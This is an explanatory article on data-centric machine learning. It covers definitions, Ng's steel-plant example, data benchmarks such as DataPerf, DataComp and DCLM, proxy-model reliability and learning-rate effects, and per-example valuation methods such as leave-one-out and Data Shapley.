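# Data-centric machine learning: improving a model by changing its training data while the learner stays fixed

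## What data-centric learning is and the case for it

Data-centric machine learning means improving a model by changing its training data while keeping the training method fixed. An engineer who wants a better spam filter can look for a better algorithm, or she can keep the algorithm and correct mislabeled emails and remove duplicates in the training data. People have cleaned data this way for as long as they have trained models. The name dates from 2021, and a research field has since formed around it, with surveys, workshops and a university course. Most writers say "data-centric AI", though Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, concede that "data-centric machine learning" might have been the better term, since AI also includes methods that don't learn from data.

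### Searching over learners and searching over data

Supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, starts from a dataset D. Each example in D pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat". A model is a function that turns an input into a prediction, using adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function scores the prediction against the label, with higher scores for worse predictions. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over D. For most modern models, training uses the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each parameter changes. A program computes the gradient on a handful of examples, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

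The learner, A, is the whole procedure that turns a dataset D into a model A(D). It includes the model's architecture, the loss, the optimiser (the rule for updating the model's parameters) and all the settings.

A low training loss does not make A(D) a good model, because the model may have memorised the answers. Practitioners therefore keep two more sets of examples out of training. They use the validation set V, which represents the goal, to compare candidates. They use the test set only once, at the end, because after a hundred comparisons on V, the best candidate's score is partly due to luck.

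Write L_V(A(D)) for the average loss of the model A(D) on V. Everyone wants this number to be small, and there are two ways to go about it:

- Model-centric work minimises L_V(A(D)) over A, with D fixed.
- Data-centric work minimises L_V(A(D′)) over D′, with A fixed.

Here D′ ranges over the datasets that someone could obtain in practice from D, or from a larger pool, by permitted edits. A limit like this is necessary because otherwise a copy of the validation set would be hard to beat, even though it would be useless.

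Raschka, in *What is data-centric AI*, explains that experimenters hold either the data or the model fixed because, if they change both together, they cannot tell which change produced the gain. In a finished product the source of the gain doesn't matter, and he recommends alternating between changing the data and changing the model.

*Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the narrowest definition of data-centric learning, which is adjusting the dataset by trimming, relabelling and reweighting while keeping the algorithm fixed. Jakubik and colleagues also include what they call extension, which means adding new examples, features or labels.

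### The basic edits on five numbers

Suppose five people measure a quantity whose true value is 2, and write down 1, 2, 3, 2 and 12. The last person misread the scale and should have written 2. The learner is the mean, which is the number θ that minimises the average squared distance (θ − z)² to the entries z. It is tiny, but it counts as a learner because it has one parameter and a loss.

The mean of all five entries is 4, twice the true value. Each entry z contributes 2(θ − z) to the gradient of the summed loss. At θ = 4, the four sound entries contribute 6, 4, 2 and 4, a total of 16, and the 12 contributes −16. The one bad entry cancels the four sound ones, so training stops at 4 instead of 2.

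| Edit | Calculation | Model | Squared error against the target of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 12) / 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Trim the 12 | (1 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Relabel the 12 as 2 | (1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Give the 12 a weight of 0.1 | (1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1.2) / 4.1 | about 2.24 | about 0.06 |
| Trim the 1 instead | (2 + 3 + 2 + 12) / 4 | 4.75 | about 7.56 |

The edits require different amounts of knowledge. Relabelling requires the right answer. Trimming requires only a well-founded suspicion, but it loses one example. Reweighting suits someone who half suspects the entry, because it removes most of the damage. The last row shows that the same operation on the wrong entry makes the model worse than no edit at all. With five numbers, one can measure each entry's effect on the error by retraining five times, leaving out a different entry each time. That is infeasible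 with a billion documents, so researchers developed influence scores, which estimate an example's effect without retraining.

There is a model-centric repair too. Replace the mean with the median, leave the data alone, and the answer is 2.

### Andrew Ng's campaign and the steel plant

The name comes from Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research lab and runs Landing AI, which sells visual-inspection software to factories. In *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (2021), a talk from that October, he says he began arguing for the idea publicly at an event on 24 March. His letter to readers after the event, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, gives the formula "AI systems = Code + Data". He argued that researchers had spent decades holding the data fixed and improving the code, and that for many practical applications it was time to do the reverse. By June, Forbes had published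 *Andrew Ng Launches A Campaign For Data-Centric AI* (2021). Ng also launched a competition in which entrants could change only the dataset. By autumn, he reported, the phrase was on the homepages of companies such as Snorkel AI and Scale AI, which, like his own company, sell data tools and services.

Ng's standard example is a steel plant that wanted software to find 39 kinds of defect in sheets of steel. The existing system was 76 per cent accurate. Several teams spent months trying new model architectures and settings without improving on that. One of Ng's engineers then worked on the data for about two weeks and raised accuracy above 90 per cent. 1Cademy's *Comparison of Improvements to Code and to Data* (2021), a page of study notes, gives the result as it is usually quoted, with a gain of 0 points from the model work and 16.9 from the data work. The company's own brochure, Landing AI's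 *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* (2021), puts the starting accuracy at 70 to 80 per cent and the final accuracy at 93, with an improvement of "more than 20%" in the headline. These figures are compatible, because a rise from 76 to 93 per cent is 17 points, which is 22 per cent of 76.

The fault Ng described was inconsistent labelling. About 30 of roughly 10,000 images showed specks of lubricant, and two people had drawn the boxes around the specks in different ways. Either way was reasonable, but mixing them made the specks harder for the model to learn. The example illustrates the problem well, but most of the 17-point gain must have come from other corrections. The 30 images are 0.3 per cent of the data, and one class in 39 can add at most 2.6 points even if every class counts equally.

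Such a story shows that a plant can have a data fault that no amount of work on the model will fix, and that an engineer with the right tool can find it quickly. It does not show how large the gain usually is, because the person who chose the story sells the tool. The comparison was also uncontrolled, because different people worked on the model and the data at different times. Finally, if the same two annotators labeled the plant's test images, making those labels consistent would raise measured accuracy even for an unchanged model.

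*A Light in the Dark* (2022), a study of industrial computer vision, used a better design. It tested changes to the model and changes to the data separately, then combined the most promising of each. To make the comparison fair, it also applied the best data change to the best pre-trained model. Its data changes were mostly augmentation (adding rotated or blurred copies of images), which is very different from resolving disagreements between annotators, so "data work" in one study may have little in common with "data work" in another. *Model-Centric or Data-Centric Approach?* (López de la Rosa, Gómez-Sirvent and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two approaches in the steel industry, on surface defects from hot rolling.

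### A map of the tasks

Ng's definition, "systematically engineering the data", doesn't specify which tasks count. Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023) try to settle this in their survey *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, which sorts the literature by goal. The journal version appeared in ACM Computing Surveys in January 2025.

| Goal | Parts | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training data development | Collection, labelling, preparation, reduction, augmentation | Finding and merging datasets, crowdsourced labelling, active learning, cleaning, feature selection, instance selection, upsampling |
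| Inference data development | Evaluation on familiar and on shifted data, prompt engineering | Testing on slices of the population, adversarial examples, writing prompts |
| Data maintenance | Understanding, quality assurance, storage and retrieval | Visualisation, valuation of examples, quality checks, faster queries |

Much of the first row fits the narrow definition well. Instance selection is the same as trimming, and upsampling, which repeats examples of a rare kind, is a form of reweighting. Active learning, which uses the model's uncertainty to choose examples for people to label, builds a D′ and leaves A unchanged, as does writing synthetic examples. Feature selection is harder to place. Unlike trimming, which drops rows of the data table, it drops columns, and a model with fewer inputs usually has fewer parameters, so the learner changes along with the data.

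The other two rows fit the definition only loosely. A new evaluation set changes V, the measure of performance, but not D. Prompt engineering involves no training, because the model A(D) is already finished and only the user's request varies. Faster storage may matter a great deal to an engineer, but it doesn't affect the loss. Valuation changes nothing by itself, but most of the edits depend on it because someone has to decide which examples to edit.

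Zha and colleagues chose the wide scope deliberately. They describe the model as "relatively more fixed" rather than fixed, and they want to cover the life of the data from collection to maintenance. They firmly distinguish data-centric work from "data-driven" development, which uses data to guide decisions but still focuses on improving the model. Yang and colleagues use a narrow definition but still find many uses for data-centric learning: interpretability, choosing training subsets, generating synthetic data, detecting noisy labels, active learning and fairness.

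### Why data might deserve the effort

Ng's claim is narrower than the slogan, since his letter applies it especially to datasets of fewer than 10,000 examples. He says in the October talk that a consumer internet company with a hundred million images can train on noisy data and let the errors average out, but a factory cannot. In MIT Sloan's *Why it’s time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'*, he describes a manufacturer that has made only 50 defective phones. People who filter web text for language models now disagree about whether cleaning is also worthwhile at the largest scale.

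He also has a mathematical argument. Suppose a pill counts as defective when its scratch is longer than 2.5 millimetres, and every annotator applies this rule. Learning theory then suggests that the error of a suitable learner falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If annotators disagree, so that no fixed rule connects scratch and label, the error in some cases falls only as 1/√m. Cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many examples when labels are consistent, but can take a hundred times as many when they are inconsistent. These rates have unknown constants in front, so they do not predict the effect of relabelling at any particular factory, but they do explain why consistency should matter most where examples are scarce.

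Another part of the case is that data work is neglected. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners (23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa) between May and July 2020. All of the practitioners built systems for uses where errors hurt people, such as cancer detection, credit and landslide warning. The researchers looked for "data cascades", chains of events in which an early data problem causes compounding damage later. They found that 92 per cent of the interviewees had been through at least one, and 45.3 per cent through two or more.

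They traced the cascades to four causes, and one person could report several. The most common, reported by 54.7 per cent of interviewees, was change in the physical world, such as cameras shifting in the wind, sensors drifting and dust settling on lenses. The others were developers making decisions about data without knowing the subject (43.4 per cent), conflicting rewards among project partners (32.1 per cent) and poor documentation (20.8 per cent). One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed its predictions, and most of the poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Some cascades took two or three years to come to light. Interviewees said nobody had caught them sooner because publications about models lead to jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track or reward.

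This is strong evidence of neglect. The percentages are less reliable, because they rest on self-reports and some participants were recruited through personal contacts and referrals. The study also did not measure whether an hour spent on data yields more than an hour spent on the model, which the data-centric argument ultimately depends on.

*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, held between April and June 2026. The sample leans heavily towards the car industry and one author coded all the interviews, so the study is better for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are. Its best example is crash data, where the worst crashes never enter the dataset because they destroy the vehicle's recording hardware. One interviewee estimated that an analyst could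 study 10,000 crashes and still miss the tenth that accounts for 95 per cent of fatal accidents. Trimming, relabelling or reweighting the recorded crashes cannot recover the missing ones.

Another engineer said his team finds bad annotations by training a model on all the data, running it over the same data and treating an unusually high loss as a sign that the label is wrong. This works at a scale that human review cannot match. It is also circular, since a mistake repeated throughout the annotations will not produce an unusually high loss in a model trained on them.

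### Objections

The most obvious objection to data-centric learning is that it isn't new, and its advocates largely accept this. Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric AI*, a shorter companion to their survey, write that many of the topics are old and that researchers have studied feature selection for decades. Gopinath and colleagues take the idea of data quality as "fitness for use" from a 1996 paper. Ng says that some experts had long worked this way by intuition, and that he wants to make their habits systematic. The objection is right about the history, but it doesn't refute the claim that data work is worth studying.

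A more serious objection is that "quality" has no meaning apart from a purpose. One of Ng's tips is to discard bad examples, such as out-of-focus photographs. But Sambasivan and colleagues describe eye-disease models that were trained on spotless images and failed in the clinic because of a few specks of dust. One of their interviewees said that a lower-quality dataset often gave a better model. Discarding flawed images can make sense for a pill factory that controls its camera, and keeping them can make sense for a clinic that does not. The formal problem uses V to represent the purpose, but choosing a V that represents it well is still difficult. Jakubik and colleagues propose judging data quality by changes in a model's performance, but this is only as reliable as the validation set used to measure it. Sambasivan and colleagues found practitioners doing roughly this because they had no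 direct measure of the data, and the cascades went unnoticed until the system was in use.

Results may also fail to carry over to another learner or dataset. Zha and colleagues acknowledge in their shorter paper that the best data strategy may differ from model to model. In the five-number example, removing the 12 eliminates the mean's entire error but does not improve the median, which was already 2. A finding that "removing bad examples helps" is therefore about a particular dataset and learner, and a reader needs further evidence before applying it to any other pair.

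### Where the boundary blurs

Data Science Central's *Model centric to data centric AI am I missing something* objected early on that the division into model and data is too simple, and that features at least deserve their own category. Some cases on both sides of the division are hard to classify.

Weighting training examples can be described as a change to the learner or as a change to the data. Training with a weight w_i on each example minimises Σ w_i ℓ(z_i; θ) / Σ w_i, where ℓ is the loss on one example. This changes the loss function, which is part of the learner. Repeating examples in the data can give the same result with the loss function unchanged. If each of the four sound measurements appears ten times and the 12 appears once, the ordinary mean is 92/41, or about 2.24, exactly the value that a weight of 0.1 on the 12 gave. The two descriptions are equivalent for a learner that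 finds the true minimum.

A workable test for a data-centric method is whether someone could save its result as a file and give it to a colleague with a different learner. A fixed list of example weights passes, but a rule that lowers the weight of any example whose loss is high during training fails, because it depends on the model's state at each step. Such a rule is part of the learner. The test conflicts with some common usage. MIT's *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, the first lecture of its course on the subject, counts curriculum learning as data-centric. Curriculum learning changes only the order of the examples, presenting easy ones before hard ones, and most engineers would call the order a setting of the training procedure.

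Trimming a dataset also changes the learner's behaviour in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose D has 50,000 examples, each training step uses 100 of them, and the recipe calls for ten epochs, or full passes over the data. That makes 5,000 steps. If the experimenter trims half the examples and keeps the ten epochs, the model gets only 2,500 steps and may perform worse simply because it trained less. If she keeps the 5,000 steps, the model sees each remaining example twenty times instead of ten and has more opportunity to memorise it. Either choice is a fair reading of "the learner stays fixed". If the loss is a sum over examples plus a fixed penalty on large parameters, removing half the examples also makes the penalty count for about twice as much relative to the data. The learner's settings may also suit the full dataset better than the trimmed one. Keeping them fixed then puts the edit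 at a disadvantage, while retuning them for each dataset brings back the search over A that the definition was meant to exclude.

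## How datasets are compared when the learner is fixed

Most of the evidence for data-centric methods comes from experiments in which researchers use the same recipe to train one model on each of several candidate datasets, then score all the models on the same tasks. If one model does better, they credit its data, since nothing else differed. Zha and colleagues call a contest of this kind a data benchmark, to distinguish it from the usual model benchmark, where everyone gets the same data and submits a model.

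### Controls

Trimming a dataset can reduce the amount of training, so a fair comparison has to keep computation fixed. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) fix the pool that datasets are drawn from and the number of examples the model sees, counting repeats, so the model makes more passes over a smaller dataset. They argue against fixing computation by making every dataset the same size, because how much data to keep is one of the choices being tested.

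Chance also affects the scores. A random number generator sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its data, and a different starting number, or seed, gives a slightly different model. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained language models repeatedly on the same data and found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks for some datasets. With noise that large and one run per dataset, the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence that one dataset is better. Averaging three runs per dataset reduces this standard deviation to about 1.6 points. But repeated runs take a lot of compute, and large studies often do too few of them. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, acknowledge that they could not explore this variation sufficiently.

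A method for choosing examples also has to beat a random draw of the same size from the same pool. Otherwise, a small subset that matches the full dataset looks like a success for the method, when any subset of that size might have done as well. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers rated 62,562 reasoning examples by how well structured they were and trained a model on the best 15,607. It scored 69.5, the same as with the full set. Training on 15,607 random examples gave 69.0, a difference well within the noise. The researchers had predicted that their method would beat random selection by more than 2 points. *DataSense-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents choose training data, reports each agent's gain over a random selection of equal size.

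Finally, a model that has seen the test questions in training can answer them from memory. Gadre and colleagues ran a duplicate detector over 16.8 billion images and removed the roughly 3 per cent that nearly matched a test image. Li and colleagues did not remove test matches from their pool, but they released tools for finding them. To see whether leaks explained their results, they searched their best dataset for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, that appeared with at least one of the answer options. After they deleted the matches and retrained, the MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked questions of this kind probably did not produce the original score.

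### The 2021 competition and DataPerf

In Ng's 2021 competition, entrants tried to improve a dataset of handwritten Roman numerals for a fixed model, a shortened version of the image network ResNet-50. The starting set had 1,500 images, according to Bescond's *How I Won the First Data-centric AI Competition*. Entrants could delete, relabel and add images up to a limit of 10,000, and the organisers scored the resulting model on hidden test images. According to Ng's letter *Congrats to the Data-Centric Competition Winners!*, 489 individuals and teams submitted 2,458 datasets. The model reached 64.4 per cent accuracy with the original data and between 86.034 and 86.405 per cent with the three best entries. Human accuracy was 90.2 per cent.

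The test set had 2,420 images, so the top and bottom of that winning range differ by nine images, and the order of the winners is mostly luck. The gain of about 22 points is far too large to be luck, but it does not measure cleaning alone, because entrants could make the dataset several times larger. Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues (2022) write in *DataPerf* that they had expected entrants to find and fix labelling problems, but strategies for selecting and augmenting images did best.

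DataPerf grew out of that competition. It is a set of five benchmarks that MLCommons, an industry and academic association, maintains. Most use small models on precomputed features, so that scoring an entry takes little compute. DataPerf does not test entries across a series of model sizes.

| Benchmark | Fixed model | What entrants submit | Measure | Baseline results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech selection | Simple classifiers on speech features | At most 25 or 60 clips per language, from a noisy corpus in 50 languages | F1, which combines missed words and false alarms | English with 25 clips: 0.49 with the error-finding tool Cleanlab, 0.32 with a cross-validated search |
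| Vision selection | Classifiers for "cupcake", "hawk" and "sushi" | A subset of the Open Images collection | F1 | 0.78 to 0.81 |
| Debugging | Decision trees on image features | An order in which to check the training labels | Share of items to fix before accuracy reaches 95% of the clean-data level | 15.54% with DataScope, 51.75% in random order |
| Data acquisition | A classifier | How much to buy from each seller within a budget | Classifier performance | 0.73 to 0.77 buying evenly, 0.68 to 0.73 from one random seller |
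| Adversarial Nibbler | Existing image generators | Prompts that look safe but produce unsafe images | Number and variety of successes | None |

The debugging result is the most informative because it includes a random control. DataScope estimates how much each training example contributes to accuracy, and checking the examples it ranked worst first cut the checking work by more than two thirds. Adversarial Nibbler doesn't involve training a model, so it falls outside the narrow definition of data-centric learning.

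### DataComp

Gadre and colleagues applied the same design to web data. Their fixed learner is CLIP, which trains one network to turn images into lists of numbers and another to do the same for captions. Training moves each image's list closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. The trained model can classify an image by finding the closest of several candidate captions, without further training.

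The full pool contains 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. There are four scales, each with a pool ten times larger than the one before. The smallest has 12.8 million captioned images and takes 4 GPU hours to train on, while the largest takes about 40,000. Larger scales use larger networks, but everyone at a given scale uses the same one. The evaluation covers 38 sets of classification and retrieval tasks.

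With no filtering, the largest model scored 72.3 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The best filter kept 1.4 billion image-caption pairs and raised the score to 79.2 per cent. It combined two rules. One kept the 30 per cent of pairs whose image and caption matched best, as scored by an existing CLIP model, and the other kept images that resembled ImageNet's training images. OpenAI's original CLIP scored 75.5 per cent with the same architecture and compute.

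Random subsets never improved on the whole pool, and small ones did much worse, so the gain came from which pairs the filter kept. ImageNet accuracy overstates the benefit of a filter that selects images similar to ImageNet's. The gain over no filtering was 6.9 points on ImageNet but 4.2 across all 38 test sets, and a different filter did better on retrieval tasks.

### DataComp-LM and its winning recipe

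DataComp-LM, usually called DCLM, is the version of DataComp for language models. The fixed learner is a standard Transformer trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Li and colleagues collected Common Crawl pages from before 2023 into a pool of 240 trillion tokens. Entrants in the filtering track may use only a random subset of the pool, and the size of the subset depends on the scale at which they compete.

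| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Pool in tokens | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 469 billion | 26 |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 1.64 trillion | 240 |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 3.18 trillion | 740 |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 7.85 trillion | 3,700 |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 15.7 trillion | 7,300 |

A second track lets entrants mix in other sources. The evaluation has 53 tasks, and the most useful summary is the Core score, an average over 22 tasks that give a steady signal even for small models. Each task's accuracy is rescaled as (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), so random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Li and colleagues report the Core score multiplied by 100.

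After 416 baseline experiments they settled on this recipe:

1. Extract the text from the raw web pages with a program called resiliparse, which drops most menus and notices. Using Common Crawl's own extracted text instead lowered the Core score from 24.1 to 20.7 at the 1B scale.
2. Apply the hand-written rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier public dataset, which remove spam and similar pages.
3. Remove near-duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already seen. The program splits the data into 100 parts and works through each separately. It looks up every run of 13 tokens in a paragraph and deletes the paragraph if more than 80 per cent of the runs have appeared before. It deletes a whole document by the same rule. Paragraphs shorter than 13 tokens stay.
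4. Score the remaining documents with fastText, a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and keep the top 10 per cent. The classifier learns from 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web documents. The good examples are instructions with answers from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5, and questions with their top-rated answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five.

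The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens. Its score depends heavily on the details of the last step. At the 7B-1x scale the recipe scored 41.0 on Core, but using Wikipedia pages as the good examples gave 35.7, and keeping 20 per cent of documents instead of 10 gave 38.7.

Human ratings of documents can fail to predict which filter will produce the better model. Sixteen AI students and professors rated about 500 documents for usefulness. The filter that agreed best with their ratings, which prompted a language model to judge each document, produced a worse model than several fastText filters that agreed less. The effect of adding good sources also depends on the dataset. At the 1B scale, adding Wikipedia, books, code and similar material raised the Core score of C4, an older web dataset, by 2.2 points but lowered that of DCLM-Baseline by 1.2.

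The best-known DCLM result is a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64 per cent on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens, close to the 66 per cent of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. That run was not a controlled comparison, because Li and colleagues also added code and mathematics data, changed the mixture near the end of training and averaged two versions of the model. In a fairer test, they trained 7B models on about 280 billion tokens each. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8 per cent on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, scored 37.3 per cent.

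Even this gap depends on the scoring program. The program used for those figures compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters. When another program compared the probabilities of the full answers, models trained on the two datasets scored about the same. Part of DCLM-Baseline's lead may therefore come from its models' skill with the multiple-choice format, which would not be surprising, since its filter favours text resembling questions and answers.

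*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports a filter that beat DCLM's by more than 2 points when both were applied to the same data pool.

### Whether small models can choose data for large ones

Few developers have the resources to train a full-size model on every candidate dataset, so they rely on proxy runs, which are small training runs whose results they hope will carry over to larger ones. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets across scales and found that results at the 7B-1x scale had a correlation of 0.838 with those from 400M models, 0.956 with those from 1B models and 0.982 with those from 3B models. Gadre and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 for different pairs of scales. However, the filter that performed best at DataComp's largest scale did clearly worse at the smallest, where it reached 3.9 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 5.1 per cent for filtering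 only by how well captions matched their images.

A high correlation is fairly easy to get when the datasets differ a lot, but a developer usually wants to know which of two datasets is better. Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to measure how often comparisons between small models identify the better one. They trained 1,050 models, using three seeds for each combination of 25 datasets and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The datasets included well-known collections and variants with different filters, mixtures and duplicate removal. The training budget was 100 tokens per parameter, but the extra seeds below the largest size stopped after a quarter of it.

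The 25 datasets make 300 pairs. For each pair, Magnusson and colleagues took the true winner to be the dataset with the better average over ten tasks and three seeds at 1 billion parameters. Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models picked the winner in about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and got about 60 pairs wrong. A run at that size uses only about 2 per cent of the compute of a full run.

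Some of those errors are noise, and others are real crossovers, where one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones. Experiments at a single small scale cannot reveal a crossover. Fitting a curve through results at several scales could in principle, but none of the eight curve-fitting methods tested gave better decisions for the same compute. Replacing accuracy with a finer measure, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, did help. Small models get most hard questions wrong, so their accuracy barely varies between datasets, but this probability does vary. With such measures, experiments on models using 0.01 per cent of the target compute correctly predicted over 80 per cent of decisions on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two coding tests.

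*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changing the training data mostly affects small and large models in similar ways, even when their compute differs by a factor of 175, but that this agreement can break down when the proxy model is much smaller than the target model. *open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared nine datasets at four model sizes, up to 1.7 billion parameters, and found an exception. The rank of MixtureVitae, a dataset built mainly from permissively licensed text, changed substantially as the models grew.

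### Letting each dataset have its own settings

All these comparisons use the same training settings for every dataset, or for every dataset at a given scale. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unfair because a company that adopts a dataset will tune the settings to suit it. They therefore compare datasets by their performance after tuning. The best dataset is the D that minimises min_λ L_V(A_λ(D)), where λ stands for the learner's settings.

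Which of two datasets produces the better model can depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM-Baseline and on a version of it with stricter duplicate removal, using three random seeds. DCLM-Baseline produced the better model at an ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one.

They explain the reversal with a single training step. Let g be the gradient on the training data, g_V the gradient on the validation set, H the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the validation loss, and η the learning rate. Then

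change in validation loss ≈ −η (g_V · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term is the benefit of moving in a useful direction. The second is the harm from overshooting, which grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose dataset P has g_V · g = 1 and gᵀHg = 10, while dataset Q has g_V · g = 0.8 and gᵀHg = 4.

| Learning rate | Fall in loss with P | Fall in loss with Q | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
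| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0078 | P |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Q |
| Best for each (0.1 for P, 0.2 for Q) | 0.05 | 0.08 | Q |

Tuning the training settings for every dataset would take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues propose running the proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. The one-step formula does not justify this shortcut, since P ranks first in the table at the tiny rate although Q is better after tuning. The shortcut is supported by a theorem about a simplified kind of network and, more persuasively, by experiments. Across 23 datasets and more than 20,000 training runs, they compared proxy rankings with those of larger models tuned for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when the proxies used the usual learning rates and above 0.92 when they used tiny ones. The largest models tested had 1 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for frontier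 models.

In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by model size and did not adjust it for each dataset, so their 80 per cent figure measures how often they correctly predicted the better dataset under shared settings. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of DataDecide.

Li and colleagues had checked for the same problem by training 1B models on C4, RedPajama (another public dataset) and DCLM-Baseline under five combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). DCLM-Baseline came first and C4 last every time. These datasets score several points apart, whereas Wang and colleagues' reversal involved two versions of one dataset. Retuning probably doesn't change the order of datasets that are far apart, but it may change close decisions, such as how strictly to remove duplicates.

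Training settings can change how much a better dataset improves a model's score, even when they do not change how the datasets rank. In Li and colleagues' experiments at the 7B-1x scale, the fastText filter raised the MMLU score from 25.4 to 29.2 at a low learning rate and from 25.5 to 38.3 at a higher one. These results conflict with their description of the benefits of better data and better settings as largely independent.

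The number of epochs can also reverse a ranking of datasets. A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that training repeatedly on too small a sample of DCLM-Baseline could give a worse model than one pass over the larger, less filtered collection that DCLM-Baseline came from. This is one reason researchers disagree about filtering at the largest scale.

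Repetition also makes proxy runs misleading, as *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out. Suppose a source of 10 billion good tokens makes up a fifth of the training mixture. A proxy run of 10 billion tokens uses 2 billion of them once. A full run of 1 trillion tokens needs 200 billion, so it goes through the source 20 times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same data for up to about four passes is nearly as good as training on new data, and that the benefit of repetition shrinks after that. The proxy run would therefore make the source look more useful than it would be in the full run.

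A recipe designed for fresh text may also handle repeated text badly. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a pool of 1 billion distinct tokens and found that retuning the recipe for repetition improved the results. One choice it examined was whether to repeat identical batches in every epoch or reshuffle them. A comparison that keeps single-pass settings could therefore understate the value of a small, heavily filtered dataset. Wang and colleagues tested their shortcut only on single-pass training, so it does not solve this problem.

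## Estimating what one training example contributes

Comparing whole datasets shows which one is better, but anyone who wants to trim or relabel needs a number for each example. The most direct is the leave-one-out effect. Remove an example z from D, retrain, and record how the validation loss changes:

leave-one-out effect of z = L_V(A(D without z)) − L_V(A(D))

A positive value means that the loss rises without z, so z helps the model. A negative value means that z harms it.

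Measuring each example's contribution by removing it and retraining the model takes one training run per example. For 50,000 images and a model that trains in ten minutes, that comes to 347 days of computing. The estimates may still be unreliable, because removing one image in 50,000 barely changes the model, and a new random seed can change the loss more than the removal does.

### Duplicates and Data Shapley

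Leave-one-out effects can be misleading even when they are exact and easy to compute. Suppose a training set contains two identical examples, and a classifier's accuracy is 0.9 when it is trained with one or both of them and 0.5 when it is trained with neither. Removing one copy leaves accuracy at 0.9, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of 0. But deleting both because each has an effect of 0 would lower accuracy by 0.4.

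*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) values training examples using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If examples are added one at a time and the model is retrained after each, every example can be credited with the improvement it brings when added. Its Data Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. If two examples are duplicates and having either one improves the model's score by 0.4, whichever is added first is credited with 0.4 and the other with 0. Each therefore has a value of 0.2, and the two values add up to the full gain.

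If U(S) is the score of a model trained on the subset S, the value of example i is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ [U(S with i) − U(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over all subsets S that exclude i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of those subsets with the same size as S. The leave-one-out effect uses only the largest subset, which contains every example except i. Ghorbani and Zou show that this is the only formula, up to a constant factor, that meets three conditions: an example that never changes the score gets zero, two examples that always contribute equally get equal values, and an example's values for two test points add up to its value for both together.

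The exact calculation requires training a model on every subset, which is over a billion models for 30 examples. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the examples and, in each order, add examples until the score is close to that of the full dataset. One order can still take as many retrainings as the leave-one-out calculation, and a stable average needs many orders, so the method suits small learners.

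In Ghorbani and Zou's experiments, Data Shapley found mislabelled examples with fewer inspections than leave-one-out. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with logistic regression, but no better than random inspection with two other models. They also valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the full dataset, but Nottingham's healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age.

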